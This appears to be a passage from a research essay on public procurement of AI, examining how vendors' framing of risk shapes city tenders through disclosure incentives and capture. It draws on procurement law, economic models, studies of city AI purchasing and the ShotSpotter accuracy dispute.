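US federal statutes require agencies to research the market before they write new specifications and before they invite bids above a certain value, whereas UK and EU law only permit early research. The detailed rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the government began to overhaul in 2025 under an executive order meant to cut it back towards what statutes require. Agencies started to apply the shorter text through temporary deviations, so the wording has depended on the agency and the date.

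The long-standing text encouraged industry conferences, requests for information, draft tenders and one-to-one meetings. If an agency gave one potential bidder specific information that others would need to prepare a bid, it had to make that information public no later than its next general release of information.

A company's other work can bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair edge over competitors. American law calls this an organisational conflict of interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which decides protests from disappointed bidders, distinguishes three types. A company may have unequal access to information, or it may have impaired objectivity because it would have to judge its own work. The type closest to early engagement is "biased ground rules", in which a company helps set the terms of a competition it wants to enter. Congress used all three terms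 in a 2022 law ordering an update of the conflict rules, so an overhaul of the regulation can't simply abolish them.

*Lucent Technologies World Services* (2005) is a clear case of biased ground rules. Under an earlier contract, Lucent had prepared technical specifications for radio equipment for emergency services in Iraq. The Army then excluded Lucent from a competition based on those specifications, and GAO upheld the exclusion when Lucent protested. In such cases GAO asks whether the company was in a position to skew the competition in its own favour, intentionally or not, so the Army did not have to prove that Lucent had done so.

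The rule restricts companies much less when they help as part of a group. Under the wording before the overhaul, a contractor that prepared complete specifications for an existing type of product could not supply that product for a reasonable period. The ban did not apply to contractors who acted "as industry representatives" and helped an agency prepare, refine or coordinate specifications, provided government officials supervised and controlled the work. Similarly, a company that helped write a work statement, which describes the system or service an agency wants, generally could not compete for the work unless more than one contractor had helped write the statement.

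These exceptions make sense as protection for competitors, because when several companies take part in the drafting, each has a reason to object if another tries to slant the text. They protect the buyer less well from a view of risk that all the vendors share. If six chatbot vendors help an agency write its requirements, and all six regard wrong answers as a matter of user training, none of them has a reason to object. The law is therefore most relaxed where a shared view is least likely to be challenged. Supervision by officials helps only if they already know another way to see the problem.

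### What buyers gain

Governments encourage early engagement because they expect it to lead to better purchases. The benefit is easiest to see when buyers don't know what is feasible. A city that has never bought a chatbot might demand one that never gives a wrong answer, or ask for a small feature that doubles the price. An hour with a few vendors could fix both mistakes. The UK government calls the information from such talks "invaluable" for clarifying requirements and judging what the market can deliver. It adds that engagement can show where suppliers differ, bring in small and new bidders, and draw attention to costs over the life of a contract. These expectations are reasonable, but the government gives no figures for any of them.

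The European figures don't measure the effect either, because they are estimates of administrative savings from the reform as a whole. In *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*, the European Commission estimates that the reform will save €650 million a year, with €570 million going to companies and €80 million to public buyers.

The Commission has firmer evidence that a problem exists. The European Court of Auditors found that competition for public contracts had declined over about a decade and that tenders with a single bidder had become more common. Some buyers who received only one bid may have written requirements that only one company could meet, and meetings with vendors might have revealed this. Competition declined even though Article 40 was available for part of that decade, but this isn't strong evidence against consultation because the finding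 doesn't separate buyers who consulted the market from those who didn't.

Uyarra, Edler and colleagues surveyed public-sector suppliers in the UK for *Barriers to innovation through public procurement* (2014), and respondents listed a lack of interaction with buyers among the main barriers. They also complained of over-specified tenders, which describe a solution in so much detail that a better one may not qualify. Better contact could plausibly reduce that problem. But vendors would benefit from more access whether or not buyers did, so the survey is better evidence of what suppliers want than of what buyers would gain.

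Auditors have less of a stake. *The challenges in implementing digital change* (2021), a report by the UK's National Audit Office, reviewed lessons from years of government technology programmes. One lesson was that departments should spend enough time and money exploring requirements with commercial partners early. This is the best support here for the idea that engagement prevents failed projects, and it comes from people who had examined programmes in detail. But they based this judgement on cases, many of them troubled, and auditors who look mainly at programmes in difficulty can't tell how many others skipped the early talks and did well.

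The notices under section 17 could make a better study possible. Researchers could use them to identify tenders that followed market engagement, then compare the number of bids, contract changes and early terminations with those of similar tenders that had none. They would need to account for how complicated each purchase was, because buyers probably consult more before complicated purchases, which are also more likely to go wrong. Otherwise, engagement might look harmful even where it had helped.

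Most of the expected gains come from facts that a buyer can check by asking a second vendor, such as prices, delivery times and whether a feature exists. A vendor has a strong reason to correct a rival's exaggerated claims about these facts, but much less reason to correct a view of responsibility that suits both vendors.

### Why a shared framing breaks none of these rules

The city's chatbot tender could show traces of early engagement in several ways, and the rules would catch only some of them.

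| What early engagement left in the tender | Who may lose by it | What the rules on early engagement require |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement that only one vendor's chatbot meets | Other vendors | The buyer must prevent the advantage, for example by rewriting the requirement, or exclude the vendor |
| A scoring test based on questions that one vendor saw during a pilot | Other vendors | The buyer must even out the advantage, for example by sharing the questions, and exclude the vendor if nothing else works |
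| Average accuracy as the only measure, on the advice of every vendor | Residents with unusual or complicated cases | Nothing, since all vendors compete on the same terms |
| No record of conversations and no right of appeal, because no vendor raised them | Residents who act on a wrong answer | Nothing, since the omission favours no bidder |

In the last two rows, the buyer could have followed every step by publishing a notice, inviting every vendor, recording each meeting and sharing all the information equally. Sharing might even strengthen the common view, because vendors who hadn't thought about responsibility for wrong answers would read what the others had proposed.

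Enforcement has the same gap. The main legal remedies in all three systems belong to companies that want the contract. GAO hears protests from actual or prospective bidders, and the UK Act lets suppliers sue over breaches. A vendor that loses because of a tailored requirement has a reason to challenge the tender, but a vendor whose framing ended up in it doesn't. Residents usually have to use slower and narrower routes, such as asking a court to review the decision. Anti-corruption measures don't fill the gap either. The proposed EU Act would require electronic integrity declarations in high-risk procedures and would use Arachne+, a data-mining tool that helps detect fraud and conflicts of interest. These measures target hidden misconduct, so they wouldn't address a vendor openly arguing that users need more training.

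Competition still gives the buyer's judgement some indirect protection. When vendors disagree about risk, a company that could lose the contract because the tender favours a rival's view will probably complain. Open-source developers, for instance, would soon object to a definition of safety that only closed models could meet. This protection disappears on questions where vendors agree.

It may be wise for the law to go no further. Section 12 of the UK Act already requires buyers to have regard to the importance of maximising public benefit, and elected councils answer to voters for what they buy. A judge would struggle to decide whether a city had learned from its vendors or merely adopted their framing, because the documents can be identical in both cases. Officials who feared being sued over this might stop talking to vendors and go back to writing tenders that nobody can fulfil.

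That argument works better if voters can see where the view of risk in a tender came from, which the legal minimum seldom allows. Buyers may do more than the minimum, for example by writing down their own view of the risks before the first meeting. None of the three systems requires buyers to hear from anyone without a commercial interest, but in the UK they may invite residents' groups or academics as the "other persons" in section 16.

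## How can a vendor's account of risk enter a buyer's requirements?

A vendor's account of risk can get from a meeting into a tender in four lawful ways. The vendor can choose which facts the buyer hears, and it can supply wording and measures that the buyer copies. It can make the first proposal, which everyone else then edits. It can also build a relationship that leads the buyer to trust its claims more than a stranger's. A vendor can do all four through a single free pilot.

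### True facts, carefully chosen

A vendor can shape a buyer's view of risk without saying anything false, by choosing which information to share. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. Every figure may be right, but the buyer doesn't know which models the salesman left off. Similarly, a chatbot vendor may show a city its product's average accuracy, its satisfaction scores and a smooth demonstration. The city may then write a tender that deals sensibly with what the vendor presented but omits what the vendor left out.

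Early meetings also teach the vendor about the buyer, which helps it choose what to disclose. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models sellers and political campaigners who find out what people care about before deciding what to tell them. A vendor who hears that councillors worry about waiting times will bring figures on waiting times. The buyer then gets relevant facts instead of a standard brochure, and the paper shows that both sides can gain.

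Buyers can try to counter a vendor's selective disclosure by asking for what is missing, but whether that works depends on the kind of claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two main approaches in economic theory. In one, sellers can withhold information but can't lie, because buyers can verify whatever they see. In the other, sellers can say anything without penalty. Most claims fall between these extremes. An audited error rate is close to the first, and a promise that staff will soon get used to the system is close to the second.

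### What a vendor's silence is worth

Suppose several vendors have measured how often their chatbots give residents a wrong deadline, and the city assumes the worst of any vendor that withholds its figure. The vendor with the lowest rate publishes to avoid that assumption. The vendor with the next lowest rate would then be grouped with the worse vendors if it stayed silent, so it publishes too. The same reasoning applies to each vendor in turn, until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing. The city therefore learns every vendor's rate without having to trust any of them.

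That result depends on what the city already knows. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision maker may not need competition between interested parties to get all the relevant information if it is strategically sophisticated and understands both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If it lacks that understanding, competition is generally not enough, unless the parties' interests are so opposed that each has a reason to reveal what the other would hide.

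Vendors in practice may disclose less neatly, since some have good results and never publish them. Suppose 30% of chatbots have a particular flaw, such as quoting last year's benefit rules. Vendors without the flaw publish their test results 80% of the time, and vendors with it never do. The city asks a vendor for its results and gets no answer. Out of 100 such vendors, 30 have the flaw and stay silent. Of the other 70, 56 publish and 14 don't. The flaw is therefore present in 30 of the 44 silent cases:

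0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68

A naive buyer learns nothing from the missing answer and still assumes a 30% chance of the flaw. The city might be willing to pay staff to check benefit answers only if the flaw is more likely than not. In that case, a sceptical buyer will put those checks in the tender and a naive one won't, although both asked the same question and got the same response.

The calculation works only because the city asked. Every vendor leaves thousands of things unmentioned, mostly because nobody has raised them. A buyer who has never thought about outdated rules has no estimate to revise and won't notice that they are missing from the slides. That buyer is worse off than the naive buyer, who knows the flaw exists and may mention it in the tender.

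Experimental evidence supports the assumption that some buyers are naive. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could disclose or withhold private information from receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, which a city that buys a chatbot every five years rarely gets.

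### When nobody can check the claim

Before signing a contract, a buyer can't verify some of the most useful things a vendor knows, such as how closely staff will have to watch the system. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows something and a listener who must act on it, when the two want different things. In the model, the expert in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the listener does better as their interests get closer.

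For example, suppose staff ought to check some share of the chatbot's answers. Any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely to be right, and only the vendor knows which one is. The vendor always wants the city to check 10 percentage points less than the right share, because checking makes the product look expensive. If the city believed any number it heard, the vendor would subtract 10. If the city knew this and added 10 back, the vendor would subtract 20, and so on, until the city could learn nothing from an exact number.

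The vendor can still be believed if it chooses between two vague statements. It says "little checking" if the right share is below 70% and "a lot of checking" if it is above. The city responds with the middle of the range, 35% or 85%. When the right share is exactly 70%, the vendor would like 60%, halfway between the city's two responses, so it doesn't mind which statement it makes. Below 70% it prefers the first statement and above 70% the second, so it has no reason to lie.

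The city still loses a lot, because it settles on 35% after hearing "little checking", when the right share could be 5% or 65%. If the vendor wanted only 1 point less than the city, it could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. If it wanted at least 25 points less, it would always say "little checking", and the city would learn nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing, but reveals nothing when their interests are directly opposed.

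More scepticism won't help here, because the city in this example already recognises the vendor's bias. The city could make the claim checkable, for instance by having staff review every answer during a one-month trial. It could also bring the vendor's interests closer to its own with a contract that makes the vendor pay for wrong answers.

### A flaw that every product shares

In these examples both sides know what the question is. But a framing of risk partly determines which questions come up at all, so the buyer needs somebody to raise the ones it hasn't thought of. Competitors will do that when the answer favours them. A vendor that runs its model on the city's own servers will point out that a rival can change its model without notice. The rival will explain how much work it takes to keep those servers secure, so after meeting both vendors the city knows about both problems.

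But suppose every chatbot on the market sometimes gives a confident wrong answer that residents can't tell from a right one. A vendor that brings this up makes its own product look as bad as its rivals', and the city may decide to keep its call centre and buy nothing. Vendors therefore point out faults specific to a rival's product, but gain nothing by raising a fault that all their products share.

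In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) prove something similar for hidden charges. In their model, sellers of the same product charge a visible price, which can't fall below a certain floor, and an extra amount that naive customers ignore until one seller reveals it. Revealing it costs nothing and informs every customer about every seller's hidden charge. Suppose the product costs £80 to supply, the visible price is at its floor of £70 and the hidden charge is £60. If no seller reveals the charge, the profit on each customer is £50. Informed customers would pay at most £100, so a seller that revealed the charge could earn only up to £20 on each customer, but it would attract all of them.

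With two equal sellers, each serves half the market, and hiding the charge is worth £25 to each seller per customer in the whole market, so both hide it. With three, hiding it is worth less than £17, so revealing the charge is more profitable and at least one seller does so. But if informed customers would pay only £75, nobody could sell the product honestly at a profit, and every seller would hide the charge even if there were a hundred of them.

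A seller who reveals a hidden charge can also drop it, but an AI vendor cannot remove a shared flaw in the underlying technology just by admitting to it. *The Market for Deceptive Products* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2012), an earlier version of the work, covers this case in a footnote. Where customers overestimate what a product is worth and only one kind of product is on sale, sellers never have an incentive to correct them. Sellers' silence is therefore most stable in the case closest to a flawed chatbot.

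One could object that vendors aren't the only people who talk about chatbots. A new entrant could fix the flaw and advertise the fix. Insurers who pay for mistakes have a reason to look for them, as do researchers and journalists.

The model partly supports the hope that a new entrant will speak up. When a product is worth having and many sellers share the market, at least one earns so little from hiding the charge that it prefers to reveal it. A company with a better product may also speak up, especially if it sells little else. Heidhues and colleagues mention Vanguard, which specialises in low-cost funds, but they expect such companies to do little if educating customers costs money and they have little market power. The entrant also needs a product without the flaw. A company that offers a call-back service has a reason to raise the problem of chatbots' wrong answers, but a city that has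 announced a market consultation on chatbots probably hasn't invited it.

Insurers may be a weaker check than they seem because they learn from claims. A resident who misses a housing benefit deadline because of a chatbot may never find out why, or may not think a month's benefit is worth a lawsuit, so an insurer would never learn of the loss. An insurer would learn of leaked medical records, and a buyer could learn a good deal from its questions about such leaks or its refusal to cover them.

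Researchers and other outsiders seem most likely to point out a flaw that vendors share, but officials may not listen. Kwak recalls that in 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised the argument, and Fed policy did not change.

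Vendors occasionally break the pattern, as Anthropic did over autonomous weapons, but its loss of the US Department of Defense as a customer won't encourage others to do the same.

Somebody may well raise a shared flaw eventually, as the objection says, but the buyer needs to hear about it before the tender comes out, and early meetings with vendors alone won't bring it up. Once an outsider has raised the question, asking the vendors becomes useful again. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all chatbots have a certain flaw and a 70% chance that none do, and clean vendors again publish 80% of the time. The city asks three vendors, and all three stay silent. If their products were clean, that would happen only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the chance that they all have the flaw is now about 98%. This assumes that each vendor decides separately whether to publish. If nobody has yet devised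 a test for the flaw, all three would be silent anyway, and the city would learn almost nothing from their silence.

### Ready-made wording and measures

Officials have to turn conversations into documents, often in a hurry. A vendor can make that easier by sending a definition, a sample clause or a standard test for the official to paste into the tender. That text can reflect the vendor's view of what counts as a failure, even if the official understood the vendor's argument and disagreed with parts of it.

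Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, describes how specific firms' requests to a regulator can be. When the Federal Reserve was writing rules under the Dodd–Frank Act after the financial crisis, firms asked it for particular exemptions, clearer or deliberately vaguer definitions, and changes to formulas. One question was what counted as a "debit card network". The Federal Reserve decided that American Express, PayPal and LevelUp did not run one, which left them free of price ceilings aimed at networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Libgober thinks the decision was arguably good for competition, so a definition that suits a firm may also suit the public. The requests come from public comment letters, but Libgober's impression from meeting logs is that firms asked for much the same things in private.

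How risk is measured can matter as much as how it is defined. Kwak describes how the US Securities and Exchange Commission let major investment banks use their own internal models to calculate their capital, which gave them more room to take on debt. In exchange, the Commission got new oversight powers, but it hardly used them. Officials can accept an industry's measure in good faith, especially when the old one is poor. International capital rules had treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The statistical models that banks preferred had the support of famous economists but had been tested little in practice. A city with no measure of its own is in a similar position when a vendor offers average accuracy on a standard set of questions as the measure.

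The city could test such a measure by taking twenty complaints that its call centre handled last year and working out how the measure would have scored each one. If a wrong date that cost someone a month's rent counts the same as a wrong opening hour, officials will see that average accuracy ignores how much harm each error does. The test takes an afternoon and no technical knowledge, but officials won't run it unless somebody already suspects the measure.

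### The first proposal

A vendor's first proposal can shape a tender even if the buyer copies none of its wording. People tend to start from the first figure they hear and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a vendor suggests that a city keep records of conversations for seven days. The city's lawyer asks for thirty, and they settle on fourteen, which feels to everyone like a compromise. If the talks had started from how long a resident might need to challenge a benefit decision, which could be a year, fourteen days would have looked far too short.

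It is hard to say how much of this is psychology, because going first also has practical advantages. Libgober points out that meetings during the preparation of a rule take place before the published proposal has set the baseline, and reach the officials with discretion when they have the most of it. By the time others comment on the published draft, officials have less discretion left. Libgober offers this as one explanation of why meetings might help firms more than written comments do, but is cautious about claiming that meetings cause the results. If the explanation is right, a vendor's early draft could succeed even with unbiased officials, because anyone who wants to change it later must find the time and the arguments.

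A buyer can reduce a vendor's influence on its requirements by writing its own draft before the first meeting, or by asking several vendors for drafts at once. Several drafts help only if they differ, and if all the vendors share a flaw, their drafts may all omit the same clause. Writing first also anchors the buyer to its own draft, so if that draft starts from a bad idea, the buyer may move too little towards a vendor who knows better.

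### Identity, status and relationships

In Kwak's account of cultural capture, officials are more likely to adopt positions from people they see as members of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), and people in their social networks (relationships). Each channel makes officials trust a vendor's account more than they would the same account from a stranger.

The evidence for identity comes mostly from experiments. When researchers sort people into groups at random, people give more money to members of their own group and trust them more. Officers in a Swiss military training programme trusted members of their own platoon more, although platoons were assigned at random. Kwak gives an example from regulation. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution, where a company executive mistook an employee of the bank regulator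 for a member of the new team. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Status can influence people even when it has no connection to the subject. In one experiment, researchers labelled some people "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and those people received higher offers of money. Kwak thinks the wealth, glamour and Nobel Prize winners of finance gave regulators reason to find its ideas attractive.

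Relationships can start with very little. Kwak attended a US Treasury briefing for bloggers, where the only material benefit was cookies, and quotes another blogger who left a similar meeting with more sympathy for the officials: "I have been corrupted, a little." Companies are also better able to keep meeting officials month after month. In early 2011 the head of the American derivatives regulator estimated that more than 90% of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

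These channels can weaken a buyer's scepticism. An official who likes the vendor's account manager may take an unanswered question for an oversight, and so go back to assuming 30% when the calculated figure is 68%. Kwak expects the influence to be strongest where officials and industry are alike and know one another, where the industry has high status and a social purpose that officials can identify with, and where the issues are technically complex. Buying AI is complex, and the best-known developers have high status. A city may instead be dealing with a local reseller whose staff have little status but used to work alongside its officials, in which case identity and relationships probably matter more than status.

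A buyer's staff may also resist a vendor's framing if they already identify with another group or cause. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. By the same logic, a city could include a housing benefit caseworker in the buying team, since that person is likely to identify with residents. Kwak also suggests longer bans on lobbying by former officials and appointing a devil's advocate.

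Kwak (2016) acknowledges in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that all of this is difficult to prove, because regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause and hardly anyone collects data on, for example, which regulators and lobbyists have children at the same school.

Breaking off relationships would also deprive buyers of information. Kwak notes that close, repeated contact can encourage people to cooperate and share useful facts. Sobel and Crawford's result supports this, because a vendor who wants to be welcome back next year has interests a little closer to the buyer's and can therefore credibly say more. An official who knows the account manager well may get franker answers than a stranger would, but may also be less inclined to doubt the answers that aren't frank.

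## What do public buyers of AI learn from vendors, and what do they do with it?

Public buyers of AI learn most of what they know about a system from the company selling it. Interviews with officials and vendors are good evidence of this dependence, but much weaker evidence on whether officials adopt the vendors' view of the risks, because hardly anyone has recorded what officials thought before they first met the vendors.

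### What vendors write on the AI FactSheet

Some American governments have tried to decide for themselves what vendors should disclose. In 2023 a group of state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition to share tools for buying and overseeing AI, and more than 600 public bodies have since joined. Its best-known tool is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on what a system is for, what data went into it, how well it performs and who oversees it. In practice a vendor has to complete one to join, and the coalition keeps a searchable registry of the answers. Its reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, so each government has to judge the quality of the answers itself.

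Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing*, collected 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the forms on a three-point scale devised by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, where 1 meant little or no relevant information and 3 meant specific information.

Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting top marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One wrote that it had gathered its data with "proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without further detail. No vendor got top marks on performance. Twenty-one gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure. Vendors that gave numbers had tested their systems on data that outsiders couldn't see. One reported "90% response accuracy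 based on internal testing", but a city couldn't tell from that whether the test included any questions about housing benefit.

Some vendors used the open questions to change the subject. The coalition hadn't defined "performance", and one vendor answered the question about it by reporting that its product cut the time staff spend writing reports by 70 to 90%. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how often the reports are wrong. Others used the form to set limits on their own responsibility, writing that results depend heavily on the customer's data, prompts and setting. This comes close to treating errors as the user's problem, but it may also be honest, since many of these companies build on another firm's model, such as GPT-4, and can't find out what data went into it.

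Vendors gave the researchers understandable reasons for omitting information. Competitors can use public records laws to read what a vendor writes to a city, and one company described its methods as "our edge". A buyer can therefore infer less from a vendor's silence than if only vendors with bad results kept quiet.

The scores depend on the judgement of two readers, and Kuehnert and colleagues treat them as evidence of patterns, not as judgements of particular products. The sample probably makes vendors look better than they are overall, because these companies had at least joined a scheme meant to promote openness. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition, attended its meetings and shared early findings with its leaders, which got them candid interviews but may have made them less critical of the form.

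### One form, three purposes

Interviewees wanted the form to do three things: advertise a product, support an assessment of its quality, and start a working relationship.

Vendors mostly cared about advertising. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and another wanted more room to show how it differed from competitors. Some officials were content with that. "I don't care about the programming," said a finance specialist in a small city, who wanted to know how the AI would solve the problem. This attitude may not come from vendors, since a finance specialist might well have said the same about a new payroll system decades ago.

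The form disappointed people as a way to assess quality. One official was always thinking about training data because of the risks to women and people of colour, but few forms had enough detail to help. Officials often relied instead on security certificates such as SOC 2, which indicate whether a company is run with reasonable care but not whether its chatbot gives the right answers.

The form worked better as a way to start a relationship with a vendor. An official described a vendor who "felt safe in the relationship with us" and gave an imperfect answer, which they then improved together. Even a vague answer could be useful, because it gave the official something to ask about. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through human review, the city can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that buyers should use the form to open a conversation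 and assess the product by other means, such as pilots and independent audits.

That conclusion seems sensible, but it relies on what participants reported. Nobody checked whether vendors disclosed more in the later conversations, or compared cities that used the form this way with cities that didn't. Kuehnert and colleagues say the form also helps by giving both sides shared terms and reference points. Shared terms make it easier to talk, but a vendor that supplies them can also pass on its view of what matters. The FactSheet offers some protection because governments wrote the questions, whereas in an ordinary sales meeting the vendor usually chooses the topics too.

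### AI that arrives without a tender

Cities usually ask vendors such questions during a formal tender, but much AI never goes through one. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities couldn't develop AI themselves, so they depended on outside suppliers.

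City rules generally let staff buy anything below a certain price with a government purchasing card. That makes sense for stationery, but it also covers many AI tools, which are free or cost very little. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Cities can also copy a contract that another government has already signed, which officials call piggybacking. Companies sometimes add AI features to software that a city already uses. Some companies give their products away, as Palantir did with predictive policing software in New Orleans. *Want Accountable AI in Government*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that key officials and council members there did not know the partnership existed.

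Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without a tender. Their sample of seven cities is too small to establish that, especially as most were large and the researchers found them through personal contacts. But even if only a third of AI purchases skip the tender, those purchases matter a great deal for framing. Without a tender, nobody has to write down what could go wrong. The city usually accepts the vendor's terms of use as they stand, and those terms determine who is responsible for errors. The vendor's framing therefore applies by default, whether or not any official agrees with it or has read it. A researcher who compared only tenders with vendors' brochures would miss this.

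Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, run by their IT staff, that could also cover free and cheap tools. In the other cities, IT staff might not hear about a purchase until a colleague was already using the product.

### What city staff could not judge or negotiate

Staff who did get to question vendors often didn't know what to ask. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives' demonstrations strongly influenced how cities understood the benefits and harms of AI. One participant's city had recently bought a chatbot, and the team had not considered that it might give people incorrect information. That risk was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. The vendor stayed silent about a flaw that all chatbots share, but the team didn't quite adopt the vendor's framing, because it seems to have had no earlier view of the risk to give up.

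Officials couldn't always use the answers vendors gave them. A privacy specialist's department asked vendors for their R-squared value, a statistic for how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but did not know what value would be good enough. Other vendors cited intellectual property and refused to tell cities how accurate a system was for different groups of people, or whether the company would train its models on the city's data. Staff also had trouble changing contracts. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that it had signed up for only five support calls.

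A city's ability to push back on vendors depended partly on its own rules. In one city, council policy required an AI review, and a technology leader turned down a product when its vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead after vendors had failed to meet the cities' standards.

The interviews also include a good example of learning, in which a vendor of autonomous drones told a city the conditions where its technology was inaccurate, and the city changed its usage policy to avoid using the drones in them. The city relied entirely on the vendor for this information, but it had fair grounds to believe it because companies rarely have a reason to exaggerate their own products' faults.

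Officials' existing concerns also mattered. Staff in cities with established privacy programmes asked vendors about training data and consent, while staff in cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke much more favourably about policing and "smart city" technology. This is the closest the study comes to showing that buyers with their own framing of risk are harder to influence. But the same local politics that produced a privacy programme could also have made officials sceptical of surveillance, whatever vendors told them.

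The two American studies are not fully independent, because Johnson, Dotan and Heidari worked on both. Carnegie Mellon University, the US National Science Foundation and the consultancy PwC supported the 2025 study. PwC advises organisations on technology, so it gains if they think they need help, but Johnson and colleagues recommend that cities build up their own staff. Google Cloud, which sells AI to governments, funded another of the few studies in this field, a 2023 report on AI procurement by the GovLab, a governance and technology research group.

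### Evidence from Britain and Europe

British buyers describe similar problems. In March 2026 techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, held a half-day workshop for vendors, buyers, lawyers and policymakers. Its summary, *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), describes vendors' disclosures as largely inadequate. Buyers rarely ask developers for model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, because most wouldn't know how to interpret them. Vendors also regularly switch on AI features in products already under contract, sometimes without telling the customer.

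An industry body has little reason to say that its members' disclosures are poor, so that admission deserves some weight. Its account of buyers is more self-interested. If buyers lack skills, the remedy is to train them, but buyers might prefer a law requiring vendors to disclose more. Both measures may be needed.

Evidence from earlier workshops is similar. In autumn 2022 a forum of UK regulators heard from 23 vendors and buyers of algorithmic systems. In *Procuring AI without understanding it*, Sanchez-Graells concluded from the forum's report that public and private buyers were acquiring AI they didn't understand and couldn't adequately monitor, but he warned that the sample was small. A contributor to Global Government Forum's *Buying AI* had heard that UK local governments couldn't hold suppliers to account or get important information from them. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement*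 (2025), an EU legal analysis, states that under-resourced authorities often have less expertise than AI companies, but it adds no new data on buyers.

The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their purchasing, consulted more than fifty practitioners and experts for *Buying AI*, its guide for officials. It found that some vendors exaggerate what their products can do, and that governments are mostly buying off-the-shelf licences for office tools, which leave little to negotiate. Most organisations were very cautious about AI, but early movers had begun "to roll back burdensome processes" for low-risk tools.

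That last finding is one of the few reports of buyers changing their approach to risk, and it could have at least three causes. Officials may have used the tools for a year and found that little went wrong, vendors may have persuaded them that the checks were excessive, or impatient colleagues may have started using the tools without permission. The guide was not meant to distinguish between these causes and does not do so.

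The other researchers didn't measure a change in framing either. Hudig, Kallina and Singh (2026) interviewed British and EU buyers, providers and procurement experts for *It's Just a Wild, Wild West*, but they were studying how governments can use their purchasing power to influence AI companies. Vendors' influence on governments comes up mostly in essays. *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that dependence on a few providers now lets vendors set the agenda instead of the state. That may be true, but none of these studies interviewed the same officials before and after they met vendors. Officials can credibly report that they lacked information, but they are unreliable on whether vendors changed their minds, since someone who has fully accepted a vendor's view will usually remember it as common sense.

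### How ShotSpotter and Chicago's watchdog counted errors

Public records sometimes provide evidence that interviews can't. In gunshot detection, for example, researchers can compare one company's measure of success with its customers' contracts and public auditors' figures.

ShotSpotter uses sensors spread across a city to listen for gunfire. An algorithm picks out suspicious sounds, and a company employee listens to each recording. If the employee decides it was a gun, an alert goes to the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, has claimed 97% accuracy with 0.5% false alarms. It wrote that this figure came from police departments' reports to the company.

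ShotSpotter commissioned Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), whose method is easy to follow. The audit counts a false alarm, a missed shooting or an alert more than 25 metres off as an error only if the police report it to the company and the company agrees after its own review. On that basis, Edgeworth confirmed an accuracy of 97.69% for about 672,000 alerts between 2019 and 2021.

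Edgeworth recognised that some police departments hardly ever report errors, which could inflate its accuracy figure. When it removed the departments that reported least, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so a few careless departments weren't inflating the figure much. But even careful departments may not be able to recognise a false alarm. Officers who reach an empty street usually can't tell whether somebody fired a gun and ran off or let off a firework, so they have no error to report.

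Chicago was ShotSpotter's largest customer. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, using police records of what officers found at the scene. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. They recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and excluding those raises the share to 10.9%.

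Both figures can be right. At Chicago's rate, police would find evidence of gun crime at 91 of every 1,000 alerts. If they reported 25 of the others as false alarms and the company accepted every report, its accuracy figure would be 97.5%. The remaining 884 alerts, where nobody knows what happened, would all count as correct.

Counting those 884 as false would be just as wrong, because a shooter may leave no casings, no victim and no witness who wants to talk. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* fairly objects that the Inspector General examined how police used the system, with incomplete data, and didn't test the technology. Some critics also overstate the result. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) write that police found no evidence at 45,620 alerts, but that number includes the 8,346 with no recorded outcome. Their main point, that customer error reports can't replace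 rigorous testing under realistic conditions, still holds.

The Inspector General also found that frequent alerts in some neighbourhoods had changed how some officers perceived and dealt with people there. No accuracy rate would capture this harm, and a company that defines risk as missed or mistaken gunshots would have no reason to measure it.

### The company's measure in city contracts

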